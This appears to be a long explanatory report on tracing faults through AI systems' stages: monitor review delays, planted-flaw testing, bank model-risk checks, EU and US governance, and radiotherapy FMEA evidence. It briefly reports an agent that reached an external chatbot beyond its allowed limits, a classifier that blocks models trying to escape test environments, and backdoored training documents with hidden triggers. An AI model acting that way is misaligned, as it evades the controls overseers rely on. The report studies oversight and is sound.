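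Clinicians' inertia is a less alarming explanation for at least part of this difference. When the researchers re-examined the major cases, they found that many were matters of judgement. Most involved omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician "follows" that kind of advice by doing nothing, whereas following good advice usually requires a change. In 62% of all visits, clinicians changed nothing in response to the tool, so inertia alone would produce a gap in the same direction. The re-examination covered only the major cases, and it is unclear how much of the 58% inertia explains.

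### Why the Kenyan trial found no difference

The same network then ran a randomised trial (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). It assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a newer version of the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed more urgent care or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference was not statistically significant.

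The first study measured how often wrong advice got past a clinician, while the trial measured what happened to patients afterwards. Harmful advice could therefore reach many notes in the first study even though patients in the trial did no worse. Even in the first study, follow-up reviews found no patient harmed by the advice. For example, a patient with a cold who receives an unnecessary antibiotic will usually recover anyway. The trial's staff learned about problems by telephoning patients on days 3 and 14, so they might never have heard about that prescription.

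The trial also measured the net effect of good and bad advice. At the 2024 rates, about 214 of the 4,693 patients in the AI group would have had harmful advice in their final notes, and about 377 would have had an existing risk reduced. If the advice changed the outcome for one in 50 of the patients in each of these categories, the tool would have caused about 4 treatment failures and prevented about 8. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, or about 47 fewer failures in a group of this size, so a net difference of 3 or 4 would have been too small for it to detect.

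The tool had also changed. In 2024 clinicians had to press a button, and the model received no Kenyan guidelines. The 2025 version read the notes automatically, followed instructions meant to align it with national guidelines, and marked its response green, yellow or red. It may have given less harmful advice than the old one, but the two studies measure this differently.

The trial makes a large net harm unlikely, since its estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, but it can't rule out rare serious harm. Only 31 patients in the main comparison died or went to hospital, 14 in the AI group and 17 in the other. Detecting a modest difference in such rare events might take a trial of more than 100,000 patients.

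In the trial, the tool also checked the clinicians' work, giving a red response when it classified something in their notes as wrong or dangerous. Experts examined 1,000 red responses and considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinicians' reaction justified in only 284 cases.

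At least 521 of the 716 unjustified responses came from clinicians who followed the advice only partly or ignored it, since only 195 followed it fully. Most of the loss therefore came after the alert. But the experts judged from records, and a clinician may have had a good reason that nobody wrote down, such as a patient who couldn't afford the drug.

### How long repair takes

In a recent incident at OpenAI, an agent reached an external chatbot. According to the company's account, which Pistillo and colleagues quote, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. Almost all the delay came after the review began, and a faster monitor could have saved at most 15 minutes.

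Staff may have spent some of that time checking whether the alert was real, or what would break if they stopped the run. Pistillo and colleagues infer from company documents that staff should either dismiss an alert as false or pause the agent within 30 minutes. If that is the standard, this case took about five times as long. Ordinary reviews can be much slower. Anthropic reports that people almost always review a transcript within a week after it is created, and within a few days when a model is new.

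Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to report *time-to-review-and-patch*, which is the sum of three delays:

total time = action to flag + flag to review + review to effective repair

Pistillo and colleagues argue that governments could treat a sudden increase in flags as a warning that reviewers are overwhelmed. For example, if an incident produced 5,000 flags and staff could handle 50 a week, the backlog would take 100 weeks to clear. They accept that staff could work faster in an emergency, but the example is still too pessimistic. Anthropic's monitors already produce about 100,000 flags a week, so another 5,000 would overload reviewers only if the automatic filter passed most of them on. Many of the flags would also concern the same event, so one decision to stop the agents could settle them all.

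The measure also covers only problems that somebody reviewed and repaired, so a flag that nobody opens doesn't raise the average, and a company that reviewed only easy cases would look very fast. Companies should therefore also publish the share of flags still unresolved after a fixed time, such as a day, and say how many of the resolved flags were closed by a person and how many by a program.

Delays in human review can matter less when a monitor blocks actions automatically. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for the company's test environments that detects when a model tries to break out or unexpectedly gains internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The agent can do nothing further even if that person takes an hour to respond, though someone still has to find out why the model tried the action.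 The drawback is that every false alarm ends a legitimate task, which is easier to accept in a test than in the middle of a customer's work.

### Planting flaws to test the whole series

The other measure that Pistillo and colleagues propose is an end-to-end miss rate. A company would plant known flaws, such as a code change with a hidden weakness, throughout its agents' work, including work that no monitor covers. It would then count how many got past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. Here is how an invented test with 200 flaws might turn out.

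| Step | Flaws left | Share that got through this step |
|---|---|---|
| Planted in the agents' work | 200 | |
| In work that a monitor covers | 170 | 85% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 136 | 80% |
| Passed on to a person by the automatic filter | 68 | 50% |
| Recognised by that person | 51 | 75% |

The end-to-end miss rate is 149/200, or 74.5%, so a company that published only the monitor's 80% and the reviewers' 75% would give a misleadingly good picture. In this example, the automatic filter loses more flaws than any other step. The company could let more flags through it, but then the reviewers would have more to read and might recognise a smaller share of the flaws.

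Pistillo and colleagues report that Apollo has planted failures in real agents' work to test automatic monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. They know of no public test of the human reviewers who come after those monitors. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. Apollo has an interest in the proposal because it might well carry out such tests itself, but the gap it points to is real. The figure of 50 reviews a week measures the reviewers' workload but not how many problems they recognise.

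The usual limits of seeded faults apply. A flaw planted in a company's code could also end up in a product if every check missed it, whereas a picture of a gun on an airport X-ray screen can't hurt anyone. The company would need a separate way to remove each planted flaw before anyone used the code, and whoever manages this would have to keep the list of flaws secret from the reviewers.

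## How do organisations use the analysis, and which stages do they leave uncovered?

A planted flaw that gets past every reviewer is useful only if somebody changes the review. The people who discover a gap often can't close it, because the data, the prompt or the monitor belongs to another department. An organisation therefore has to decide in advance who takes part in the analysis, what prompts them to repeat it, and who can hold back a release because of what it finds.

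### From a table to a routine

Suppose a bank uses a language model to summarise customers' telephone complaints. A separate program first transcribes each call, and it sometimes records "I didn't authorise that payment" as "I did authorise that payment". The language model summarises the transcript accurately, and an employee who reads the summary rejects the customer's claim for a refund. This fault is invented, but *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes summaries of customers' calls among its examples of how banks use such models. Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues work at the American bank Wells Fargo, though the views in the paper are their own.

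In the arrangement described, three groups share responsibility for a model: the business department that uses it, the developers, and a separate risk team. All three should take part in the analysis, but in this case they might not know much about transcription, and the engineer who maintains the telephone system probably does. It therefore makes sense to follow the data from the customer to the final decision and invite someone from each place where it changes form.

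The group also needs to agree on when to meet again. Bhattacharyya and colleagues want banks to test a model's implementation before use, at intervals afterwards, and whenever the model, its data source or its technical environment changes. An incident is also a good reason to meet. The group can save work by reopening the rows that the event affects instead of starting from an empty table each time.

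| What happened | Rows to reopen first | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| New data | The data rows, and every test that used the old data | The bank starts to take complaints in Spanish |
| New prompt | The prompt rows, and the limits that trigger alerts | A manager asks for summaries of at most 50 words |
| New model from the supplier | Every row whose evidence comes from the old model | The supplier retires the version the bank tested |
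| Incident | The row for that fault, and all other rows that rely on the check that failed | A customer proves that a summary reversed what she said |

People easily overlook the second half of the last row. A reviewer who missed the reversed sentence because the summary looked fluent may also be the only check on wrong names, dates and amounts. One incident can therefore reveal gaps in several rows that seemed covered.

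Each gap then becomes a task, which should state what counts as finishing it, such as catching at least 55 of 60 deliberately planted transcription errors. A task like "listen to some recordings every month" could go on for years without finding anything. The task also needs a safeguard until the check exists. For example, staff could listen to the recording before they reject any claim about an unauthorised payment. If the bank rejects 40 such claims a week and each recording takes ten minutes, this adds less than seven hours of work a week.

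When the bank decides about release, the table shows the manager each open gap, its worst effect and the temporary safeguard against it. Besides launching fully or waiting, the bank could allow limited use. Staff could use the summaries to spot common complaints, where one reversed sentence among thousands does little damage, but not to decide individual claims. A manager who accepts an open gap should do so under their own name and until a fixed date, because otherwise a temporary exception tends to become permanent.

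### How a bank divides the checking

Banks are worth examining in detail because they have long separated the people who build a model from the people who approve it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe a scheme that starts with a risk rating based on how much the business relies on the model's output, what an error would cost, how complex the model is and whether the necessary controls are feasible. The rating then sets the minimum amount of checking.

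| Who checks, and when | What they examine | Faults they are placed to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Independent risk assessors, at the start | The intended use and the possible damage | A use that is too risky for the available controls |
| Developers, the "first line of defence" | The choice of model, the prompt, and whether answers are complete, relevant and correct | An unsuitable model, a badly worded prompt, frequent wrong answers |
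| Validators, the "second line" | The developers' reasoning and data, with further tests of their own | Unrepresentative test data, fragile answers, poor results on particular subjects |
| Staff who deploy the model | Outputs in the live system, and whether the required controls are in place | A wrong setting, a missing filter, access for the wrong employees |
| Staff who monitor it, with periodic review by the second line | Agreed measures, each with a limit | Gradual decline, new kinds of question, unapproved uses |

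The validators' tests show why a second group is worthwhile. To test robustness, validators replace words in the input with synonyms or add spelling mistakes, then check whether the meaning of the output changes. In a system that looks up documents, they can also change the order of the documents. To find weak spots, they group inputs by meaning and score each group separately, because a summariser with a good average score might still do poorly on complaints about mortgages.

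Validators may also run the same prompt with the same settings in the development system and in the live one. Different outputs would point to a fault in the software around the model, the kind of fault that degraded Claude in 2025. Validators also ask whether a simpler method would be good enough. A program that copies important sentences from a transcript can't invent a sum of money, so the developers have to show that freely written summaries are enough of an improvement to justify the risk.

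Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest several automatic methods for detecting invented facts in summaries. One uses a model to check whether a summary contradicts its source. Another generates the summary several times and looks for disagreement between versions. A third turns the summary's main facts into questions, has a model answer them separately, and compares the answers with the summary. All three can make mistakes, so people also have to grade a sample.

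That sample can change the result considerably. Suppose the automatic grader flags 8% of 10,000 summaries. People find that it catches 70% of the summaries with invented facts, but also flags 5% of the sound ones. The real share of faulty summaries is then

(flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate) = (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) ≈ 4.6%.

About 460 summaries are faulty, and the grader caught about 320 of them. Roughly 480 of its 800 flags (60%) are false alarms. A bank with a limit of 5% would reject the model based on the raw figure but accept it based on the corrected one.

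The two lines are less independent than they appear in the table. For offensive language, Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend automatic filters in the live system and say that validators should test outputs with similar filters. Insults that the live filter misses may therefore also pass the validators' test.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues organised their tests around SR 11-7, American regulatory guidance from 2011. On 17 April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and two other agencies withdrew and replaced it. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank for departing from it.

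The guidance therefore still covers a statistical model that predicts which borrowers will default, but not the complaint summariser. Banks can keep their three groups and apply them to language models anyway, and large banks have good reason to. But the American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that banks now have to work out many of the problems themselves, especially with AI agents. The OCC and the other agencies said in April that they planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI.

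### Two things called gap analysis

A consultant's "gap analysis" usually compares a company's procedures with a standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. A gap in this sense is a recommended procedure that the company doesn't have. In a stage-by-stage analysis, a gap is a fault that no adequate check would catch, so the two kinds of analysis can lead to opposite conclusions about the same company.

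To help organisations compare their practices with a standard, *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) turns NIST's recommendations into a *maturity model*, a scale for judging how far those practices have developed and planning improvements. It contains 60 statements under nine topics, such as "We regularly evaluate and document security issues related to our AI systems". An evaluator scores each statement and records the evidence. The statements are divided among three phases (planning, data and model building, deployment), so evaluators don't have to answer questions about monitoring before the system exists.

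The statements deliberately describe actions that somebody can verify. An evaluator can ask to see last month's fairness report, but a claim like "Our AI systems are fair" would be hard to check. The score therefore mainly reflects whether the company does and documents the work. A monthly report could still come from a test that would never find the fault in question.

The bank in the example could do very well because it has a risk rating, two separate groups of testers, written results and a monitoring plan with limits. However, nearly all of these measures still miss the reversed sentence.

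| Check | Would it find "did" in place of "didn't"? |
|---|---|
| Developers compare summaries with transcripts | No, because the transcript already contains the mistake |
| Validators look for contradictions between summary and source | No, for the same reason |
| Validators generate each summary several times | No, because every version starts from the same wrong words |
| Validators compare the live and development systems | No, if both receive the same transcript |
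| An expert reads the summary before making a decision | Only if the expert knows the case or hears the recording |
| Monitoring with the same automatic scores | No |
| Monitoring of customers' feedback | Possibly, after the bank has rejected the claim |

The checks share a weakness, since nearly all of them assume the transcript is correct. For the review of data quality, Bhattacharyya and colleagues list private information, sampling and label quality, but not transcription errors. Their list covers many kinds of system, so the omission is understandable. A team has to add the faults of its own system, but an evaluator who only compares procedures with a general standard has no particular reason to ask how telephones affect the transcript.

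Conversely, a startup told Dotan and colleagues that it followed AI ethics practices but had no written company-wide policies, and it worried that a maturity model would miss those practices. A small company whose founder listens to calls every Friday might catch the reversed sentence and still score poorly.

Comparing procedures with a standard is still worthwhile, since a company without an incident log or an owner for monitoring can do little about a fault once it has been traced. Dotan and colleagues cite their earlier research on large companies in 2022, in which 76% reported ethical commitments, specialist staff or public contributions to the debate. Only 9% reported documenting their data and models, and 2% reported keeping an incident log, though some may keep logs without disclosing them. They warn that poor implementation can become a "misleading veneer of trustworthy processes".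 The danger is greatest when an evaluator uses the quickest version of their model, which allows one score per topic for the whole organisation without examining individual systems.

### Many tools for data, few for deployment

Companies that want to trace faults through every stage will find many more tools for some stages than for others. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, collected 226 tools for responsible AI, such as checklists, documentation templates and software that measures bias. The creators of 82 of them gave some evidence that their tool was usable or effective. Those 82 address the following stages, and one tool can count at several.

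| Stage | Validated tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Value proposition (is the system worth having?) | 14 | 17.1% |
| Problem formulation | 27 | 32.9% |
| Data collection | 41 | 50.0% |
| Data processing | 44 | 53.7% |
| Statistical modelling | 49 | 59.8% |
| Testing | 39 | 47.6% |
| Validation | 42 | 51.2% |
| Deployment | 19 | 23.2% |
| Monitoring | 22 | 26.8% |

Only three validated tools cover both the value proposition and monitoring. Two of them, a set of questions for auditors from the US Government Accountability Office and a fairness checklist from Microsoft, cover every stage in the table. Three is about what one would expect from the totals, since chance overlap between tools for the two stages would give 14 × 22 / 82, or about four. The shortage is mainly of tools for the beginning and the end, rather than of tools that connect them.

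The tools also serve some people much better than others. Developers can use 78.0% of the validated tools, but only 18.3% are for an organisation's leaders, who often make the release decision, and 9.8% are for the people a system affects. Many of the tools for affected people help only with monitoring. For example, someone could use one to discover that a company had trained a model on her messages, but too late to prevent it.

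Kuehnert and colleagues used "validated" loosely, counting even a hypothetical case study. Their search covered academic papers and tools made specifically for responsible AI, so it probably missed ordinary commercial software that engineers use to watch live systems. The shortage at the monitoring stage may therefore be smaller than it appears for technical faults such as slow servers. Commercial software seems less likely to fill the gap for questions such as whether staff trust the system too much.

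MIT's analysis of governance documents seems to show the opposite, since those documents most often mention risks at deployment and during operation. Both findings can be true because they count different things. A legislator can write one sentence requiring a hospital to monitor a model, but a researcher needs a working system, access to its users and months of outcomes to build and test a monitoring tool. Testing a new measure of bias takes only a public dataset and a computer, which probably explains part of the imbalance.

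The two counts suggest that the people who run a system have many instructions but few tools. Kuehnert and colleagues say that deployment and monitoring often depend on the judgement of the person doing the work. They mention child-abuse hotlines, where senior call workers are more likely than others to refer a report for investigation. The data stage, by contrast, has plenty of tools but gets less attention from the people who write rules.

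MIT calls the documents' emphasis "post-hoc" and recommends more attention to risks when organisations collect and process data. This makes sense for faults such as the deleted rain scenes, which take much less work to prevent than to find later. But counting mentions can exaggerate how much the documents neglect these early stages. For example, a rule requiring a bank to monitor its lending model for discrimination counts at the monitoring stage, although the bank may have to go back to the training data to comply.

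The documents also cover some kinds of risk more fully than others. Security weaknesses, poor reliability, loss of privacy and lack of transparency appear at all six stages that MIT used, while risks to society at large and those specific to the most advanced models appear at only a few stages or get little attention. A company that drew up its rows from these documents alone would start with the same imbalance.

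### Between the supplier and the company that uses the model

Some faults go uncaught because one organisation builds the model and another uses it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that suppliers share few details of how they developed their models, and that nobody can realistically test the integrity of such large sets of training data. A bank that buys a model therefore reviews published research, runs its own tests and filters the output instead of inspecting the model directly. The supplier knows more about the model but much less about how the bank uses it.

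| Fault | What the supplier has | What the bank has | Who is placed to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased training data | The data, though too much to read | Answers about its own customers | The bank for its own use, the supplier for common cases |
| Error in the bank's prompt | Requests that its staff may not be allowed to read | The prompt and the answers | The bank |
| New model that works badly with the bank's prompt | The new model | The prompt | Neither, unless the bank can test the model before the switch |
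| Planted documents with an unknown trigger phrase | The documents, hidden among billions of others | Normal answers until someone types the phrase | Neither, with ordinary tests |
| Rare error spread over many customers | The total traffic, with limited access to it | Too few cases to see a pattern | Neither alone |

A contract can solve the problem in the third row. The supplier agrees to notify the bank before changing the model and to keep the old version available while the bank repeats its tests. Without such an agreement, customers end up using the changed model in the bank's system before the bank has tested the two together.

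Rare errors are harder to deal with because each company sees too few of them to recognise a pattern. Suppose a model reverses the meaning of one answer in 20,000, and 200 companies each receive 10,000 answers a month. Together they will receive about 100 wrong answers a month, an average of half a wrong answer per company, and fewer than one company in ten will receive two or more in the same month. Even a company that notices its single case will probably put it down to chance. The supplier could see the pattern if all its customers reported such cases in the same form, but a bank may hesitate to send details of a complaint to another company.

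The OCC's guidance discusses how banks should validate products from outside suppliers, but it excludes generative AI. It therefore covers a purchased model that scores borrowers but not a purchased language model, which is usually harder to inspect.

### What European law requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility in a similar way. A *provider* develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, and a *deployer* uses it. The strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The complaint summariser would probably not count as high-risk.

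Article 9 of the Act requires a risk management system that covers the whole life of a high-risk system, with regular reviews and updates. Providers have to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, then evaluate and address them, and test the system against metrics and thresholds they set beforehand. The article doesn't prescribe a method. A table such as the ML FMEA could supply much of the required content, but a provider could also comply without measuring how many faults a check catches.

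Article 72, on post-market monitoring, requires the provider to have a documented plan for collecting and analysing information about how the system performs throughout its life, including information from deployers. Deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and report risks and serious incidents. Such reports could reveal the one-in-20,000 error, but only if deployers recognise that their single case is worth reporting.

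None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems that form part of another product

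The delay gives the European standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply. Until then, a company that wants to prepare has to decide for itself what counts as an adequate risk management system. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, shows that other parts of the Act already apply.

A deployer can also become a provider without intending to. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, says this happens when a company sells someone else's system under its own brand, modifies it substantially or uses it for a high-risk purpose. For example, a bank that starts using a general chatbot to assess borrowers could take on the provider's duties for a model whose training data it has never seen. The stage-by-stage analysis should therefore treat a new use as a trigger for review, even if the model and prompt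 haven't changed.

### What American companies have agreed to

In the United States, the largest developers have made voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed an accord with President Trump. It has four layers, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
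2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The first two layers resemble a bank's first and second lines of defence. Repeatedly requiring repairs is a strength, because many schemes stop once someone has found a fault.

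The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House announced dates on 3 December after a meeting with the companies, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. SpaceX is now listed in place of xAI.

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| By the end of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
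| By the end of January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls into force, and try to convene an independent board committee that examines whether the company is keeping to the accord |

The promises remain voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore keep every December promise before anyone outside it had tested any of its controls. The statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* also makes a weaker commitment about the board than about the auditor, since the companies only "will aim" to have the committee meet.

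The accord also covers only the developer. A bank that builds a complaint summariser on one of these models hasn't signed it, and the auditor has no particular reason to look at the bank's prompts or transcripts. Within the developer, the first layer covers training and deployment, so these controls could usually find a fault in the data only after it had affected the model's behaviour.

Auditors may interpret their task as confirming that each control exists, has an owner and produces reports, but this would only compare procedures with a standard. To find out whether the controls work, as the accord calls for, they would need to plant faults or examine past ones and follow them through to repair. This takes longer and requires access to the company's live systems, so the company that hires the auditors may prefer the quicker check.

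## Does the analysis find the right gaps, and does it reduce harm?

An auditor who accepts a company's table of faults and checks as evidence of safety is trusting the method as well as the company. Researchers can examine the method by asking four questions, listed here from the easiest to answer to the hardest:

1. Do separate teams that analyse the same process produce similar tables?
2. Do the tables include the faults that later occur?
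3. Do the detection ratings match what the checks really catch?
4. Does an organisation that carries out the analysis cause less harm than it otherwise would?

Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, which have used FMEA since the early 1990s and often keep incident databases to compare with FMEA results. Much of this evidence concerns radiotherapy, where a treatment plan passes between doctors, physicists, software and a treatment machine, so a fault can pass through several stages before it reaches the patient.

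### Two teams, one process

*Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) describes a 2009 study by Nada Shebl, Bryony Dean Franklin and Nick Barber. Two hospital teams analysed the same process, the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team mapped the steps, listed what could go wrong, rated the failures and recommended improvements.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
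| Failures | About 50 | About 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Sum of all risk priority numbers | 1,165 | 4,518 | |

Each team listed only about a third of the failures that the other found, and they disagreed about which five were most important. The capture-recapture formula gives an estimate of about 147 possible failures (50 × 50 / 17), of which the two teams together found 83. The estimate is rough because the teams may have described some of the same failures at different levels of detail.

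The totals in the last row make the disagreement look worse than it was. With about 50 failures each, the average product was 23 for one team and 90 for the other. Three ratings of 2.85 multiply to about 23 and three of 4.5 to about 90, so a difference of less than two points on each ten-point scale could produce the gap.

Some of the differences could be real, because the team members came from two hospitals where practice may vary. But *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared both maps with two weeks of observation on the wards and found the same main steps. The teams seem to have agreed fairly well about what staff do but much less about what could go wrong.

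Members of a single team disagree too. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021), members of a team at a British radiotherapy centre each scored 34 failures separately. For half the failures, their scores differed by more than five points on at least one ten-point scale. Often one person had pictured a severe but unlikely version of a mistake and another had pictured a mild but frequent one. When the researchers rescored a wrongly outlined tumour as a subtle error instead of a gross one, its risk priority number doubled from 120 to 240.

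How a team settles such differences also matters. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that different scoring procedures can rank the same failures differently. They favour discussion until the team agrees, because people then have to explain their scores. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, physicists agreed well about severity, but scores for detection and occurrence varied more once radiation therapists joined. That variation is a problem for a stage-by-stage analysis, which depends mainly on detection. It may also be useful if it reflects therapists' knowledge that people often skip a check.

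Bajaj reports much better agreement. A machine-learning engineer at Meta sorted 20 of the public incidents into classes without seeing Bajaj's answers, and the two agreed on all 20. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was therefore at its maximum:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (1 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 1

The engineer had written a related study that Bajaj draws on, which Bajaj discloses. With only 20 incidents, a true disagreement rate of up to about 14% is also plausible. The main limitation is that the engineer's task was much easier than the hospital teams' task. The engineer read a description of a past incident and chose from six classes. For example, both raters classed a Waymo incident as an evaluation failure because the description gave a gap in the evaluation data as the cause. An analyst looking for gaps in a new system has no such description.

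The raters also classed invented legal citations by their legal consequences rather than by the model error that produced them. That rule is consistent, but it doesn't identify the stage where the fault entered. The test also didn't cover whether an incident was silent, so it doesn't make Bajaj's figure of 53% any more reliable.

### Faults that nobody listed

Two teams that agree can still overlook the same fault, so it helps to compare their lists with what later goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues did this with three years of incident reports on the two antibiotics, and Gilmore and Rowbottom with two years of reports on lung treatment. In *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2015) studied the planning of a highly targeted form of radiotherapy. In *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*,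 Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024) used 15 months of staff reports from a German hospital to update an existing analysis.

| Study | Failures on the list | Relevant reports | Reports of something not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | About 50 per team | 22 | 9 (41%) |
| Yang and colleagues | 63 | 33 | 13 (39%) |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | 36 | 38 | 13 (34%) |
| Kornek and colleagues | 23 | 133 | 42 (32%) |

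The team failed to anticipate 13 of the 33 reported near misses, or 39%. Yang and colleagues give a lower figure of 17% because they divide the 13 by all 76 failures from either source, including 43 that the team had thought of but nobody had reported.

The evidence is mixed on whether the missed faults were minor. Yang and colleagues found that they were less severe than the listed ones, but an earlier conference version, *Validating FMEA Against Incident Learning Data* (2014), states that the incident system had recorded three of the 13 as severe or critical. Kornek and colleagues added 16 failures to their table because of the reports and found no significant difference in risk priority between these and the original 23.

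Many of the missed faults were things people failed to do or did late. Seven of the nine in the antibiotic study were omitted doses, which were also the most common kind of incident in the reports. At the lung centre, 11 of the 13 were delays, scheduling problems or images that staff did not take. Gilmore and Rowbottom say their team had concentrated on wrong actions. Using the guide words "missing" and "too late" seems an easy remedy, and STPA explicitly requires analysts to consider what happens if nobody gives a needed instruction. However, these four studies didn't test either approach.

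Incident databases are also incomplete. Physicists and radiographers filed all 38 reports at the lung centre, and doctors filed none. If staff overlook the same faults as the analysts, the true share missing from the lists is higher than the table suggests. A listed failure may still be worth including even if nobody has reported it. Twelve of the 23 failures on Kornek's original list never appeared in the reports, perhaps because they were rare or existing checks prevented them.

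### 79 more rows from language models

Language models can quickly lengthen a list of failures. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the Radiation Planning Assistant, the automatic tool from the hazard-testing study. Two earlier human analyses of the tool had listed 68 and 290 failures. Physicists, engineers and software developers then used four language models to look for failures missing from those lists, and got 190 suggestions. They rejected 44 as vague, implausible or irrelevant, removed 67 duplicates and kept 79.

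The earlier lists were therefore incomplete, even though one had 290 entries. It is less clear how much they missed that was important. The experts gave the 79 new failures an average risk priority number of 36, and only three exceeded 125, the threshold for high risk in an earlier study. All three concerned responsibility. Staff might assume that the tool had already done the quality checks, expect one another to do a review, or never assign anyone to check the outlines. Users at two South African clinics considered such failures plausible, though they had not encountered most of the highest-scoring ones.

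Whether a failure is new also depends on how finely failures are categorized. The highest-scoring addition was a skipped quality check, but an earlier list already had "necessary physics QA not performed". Nair and colleagues treat the two as different because the listed cause was too much trust in the automatic plan in the first analysis and confusion about who does the check in the new row. That distinction is fair, but both failures might have the same remedy, such as requiring a named person to sign off the check.

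The experts may also have rejected a useful suggestion, "hesitation to raise concerns or ask questions", which they judged not meaningful. In the hazard-testing study, several physicists had said they did not feel comfortable questioning this same tool's output or the doctors' judgement. The suggestion was too vague to act on as written, but someone could have turned it into a precise row about physicists who review outlines.

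To show that the longer list is better, the researchers would need later incidents or planted faults that the new rows helped catch. They would also need to compare it with the work of a fresh human team given the same amount of time. Each antibiotic team found about 33 failures that the other missed, so another human team might have added dozens of rows here without a language model.

A longer list also takes more time to read, and the models' ratings might not have sorted it reliably. On average, the models rated severity at 7.3, compared with the experts' 4.1, and rated detection worse, at 5.4 compared with the experts' 2.8. Their average risk priority number was 110, about three times the experts'. Nobody had measured how often staff would detect these failures, so these differences don't prove that the models were wrong.

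### Ratings against measured detection

The hazard-testing study allows a rare comparison of this kind because its planted errors came from an existing FMEA with detection ratings. Radiotherapy teams commonly use a scale that ties each rating to the share of failures that go undetected. In the version in *Determining the quality control frequency of an MR‐linac*, a 2 means at most 0.2%, a 5 means at most 2%, and a 10 means 20% or more.

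| Planted error | Rating in the FMEA | Share undetected on that scale | Reviewers who missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong lymph nodes selected for treatment | 2 | At most 0.2% | 2 of 4 doctors in training |
| Wrong dose prescribed | 3 | At most 0.5% | None of the same 4 |
| Slices missing from an outline | 5 | At most 2% | All physicists in the final round |
| Scan that cuts off part of the patient | 8 | At most 15% | At most 1 of 5 therapists |

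These samples are tiny, but the first row is hard to explain by chance. If each doctor had a 0.2% chance of missing the wrong lymph nodes, at least two of four would miss them only about once in 40,000 tests. The ratings may have taken later checks into account, such as a doctor's final review, so they aren't necessarily wrong about the whole process. But for two of the four errors, they greatly overestimated how likely one reviewer was to catch the error at a single step.

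The physicists' explanation is more useful than the rating. They saw approval mainly as a step they had to complete so that planning could continue, and they considered the outlines the doctors' responsibility. An analyst could have listed this step as a check even though the physicists did not think of it as one. Asking them beforehand might have revealed the gap without any planted errors.

The developers redesigned the form because of the doctors' result, not the rating of 2, which was too low to call for a change. The doctors said the list of lymph nodes was too condensed, so the developers separated the left and right sides of the body. Five new doctors then used the redesigned form and caught both kinds of error every time.

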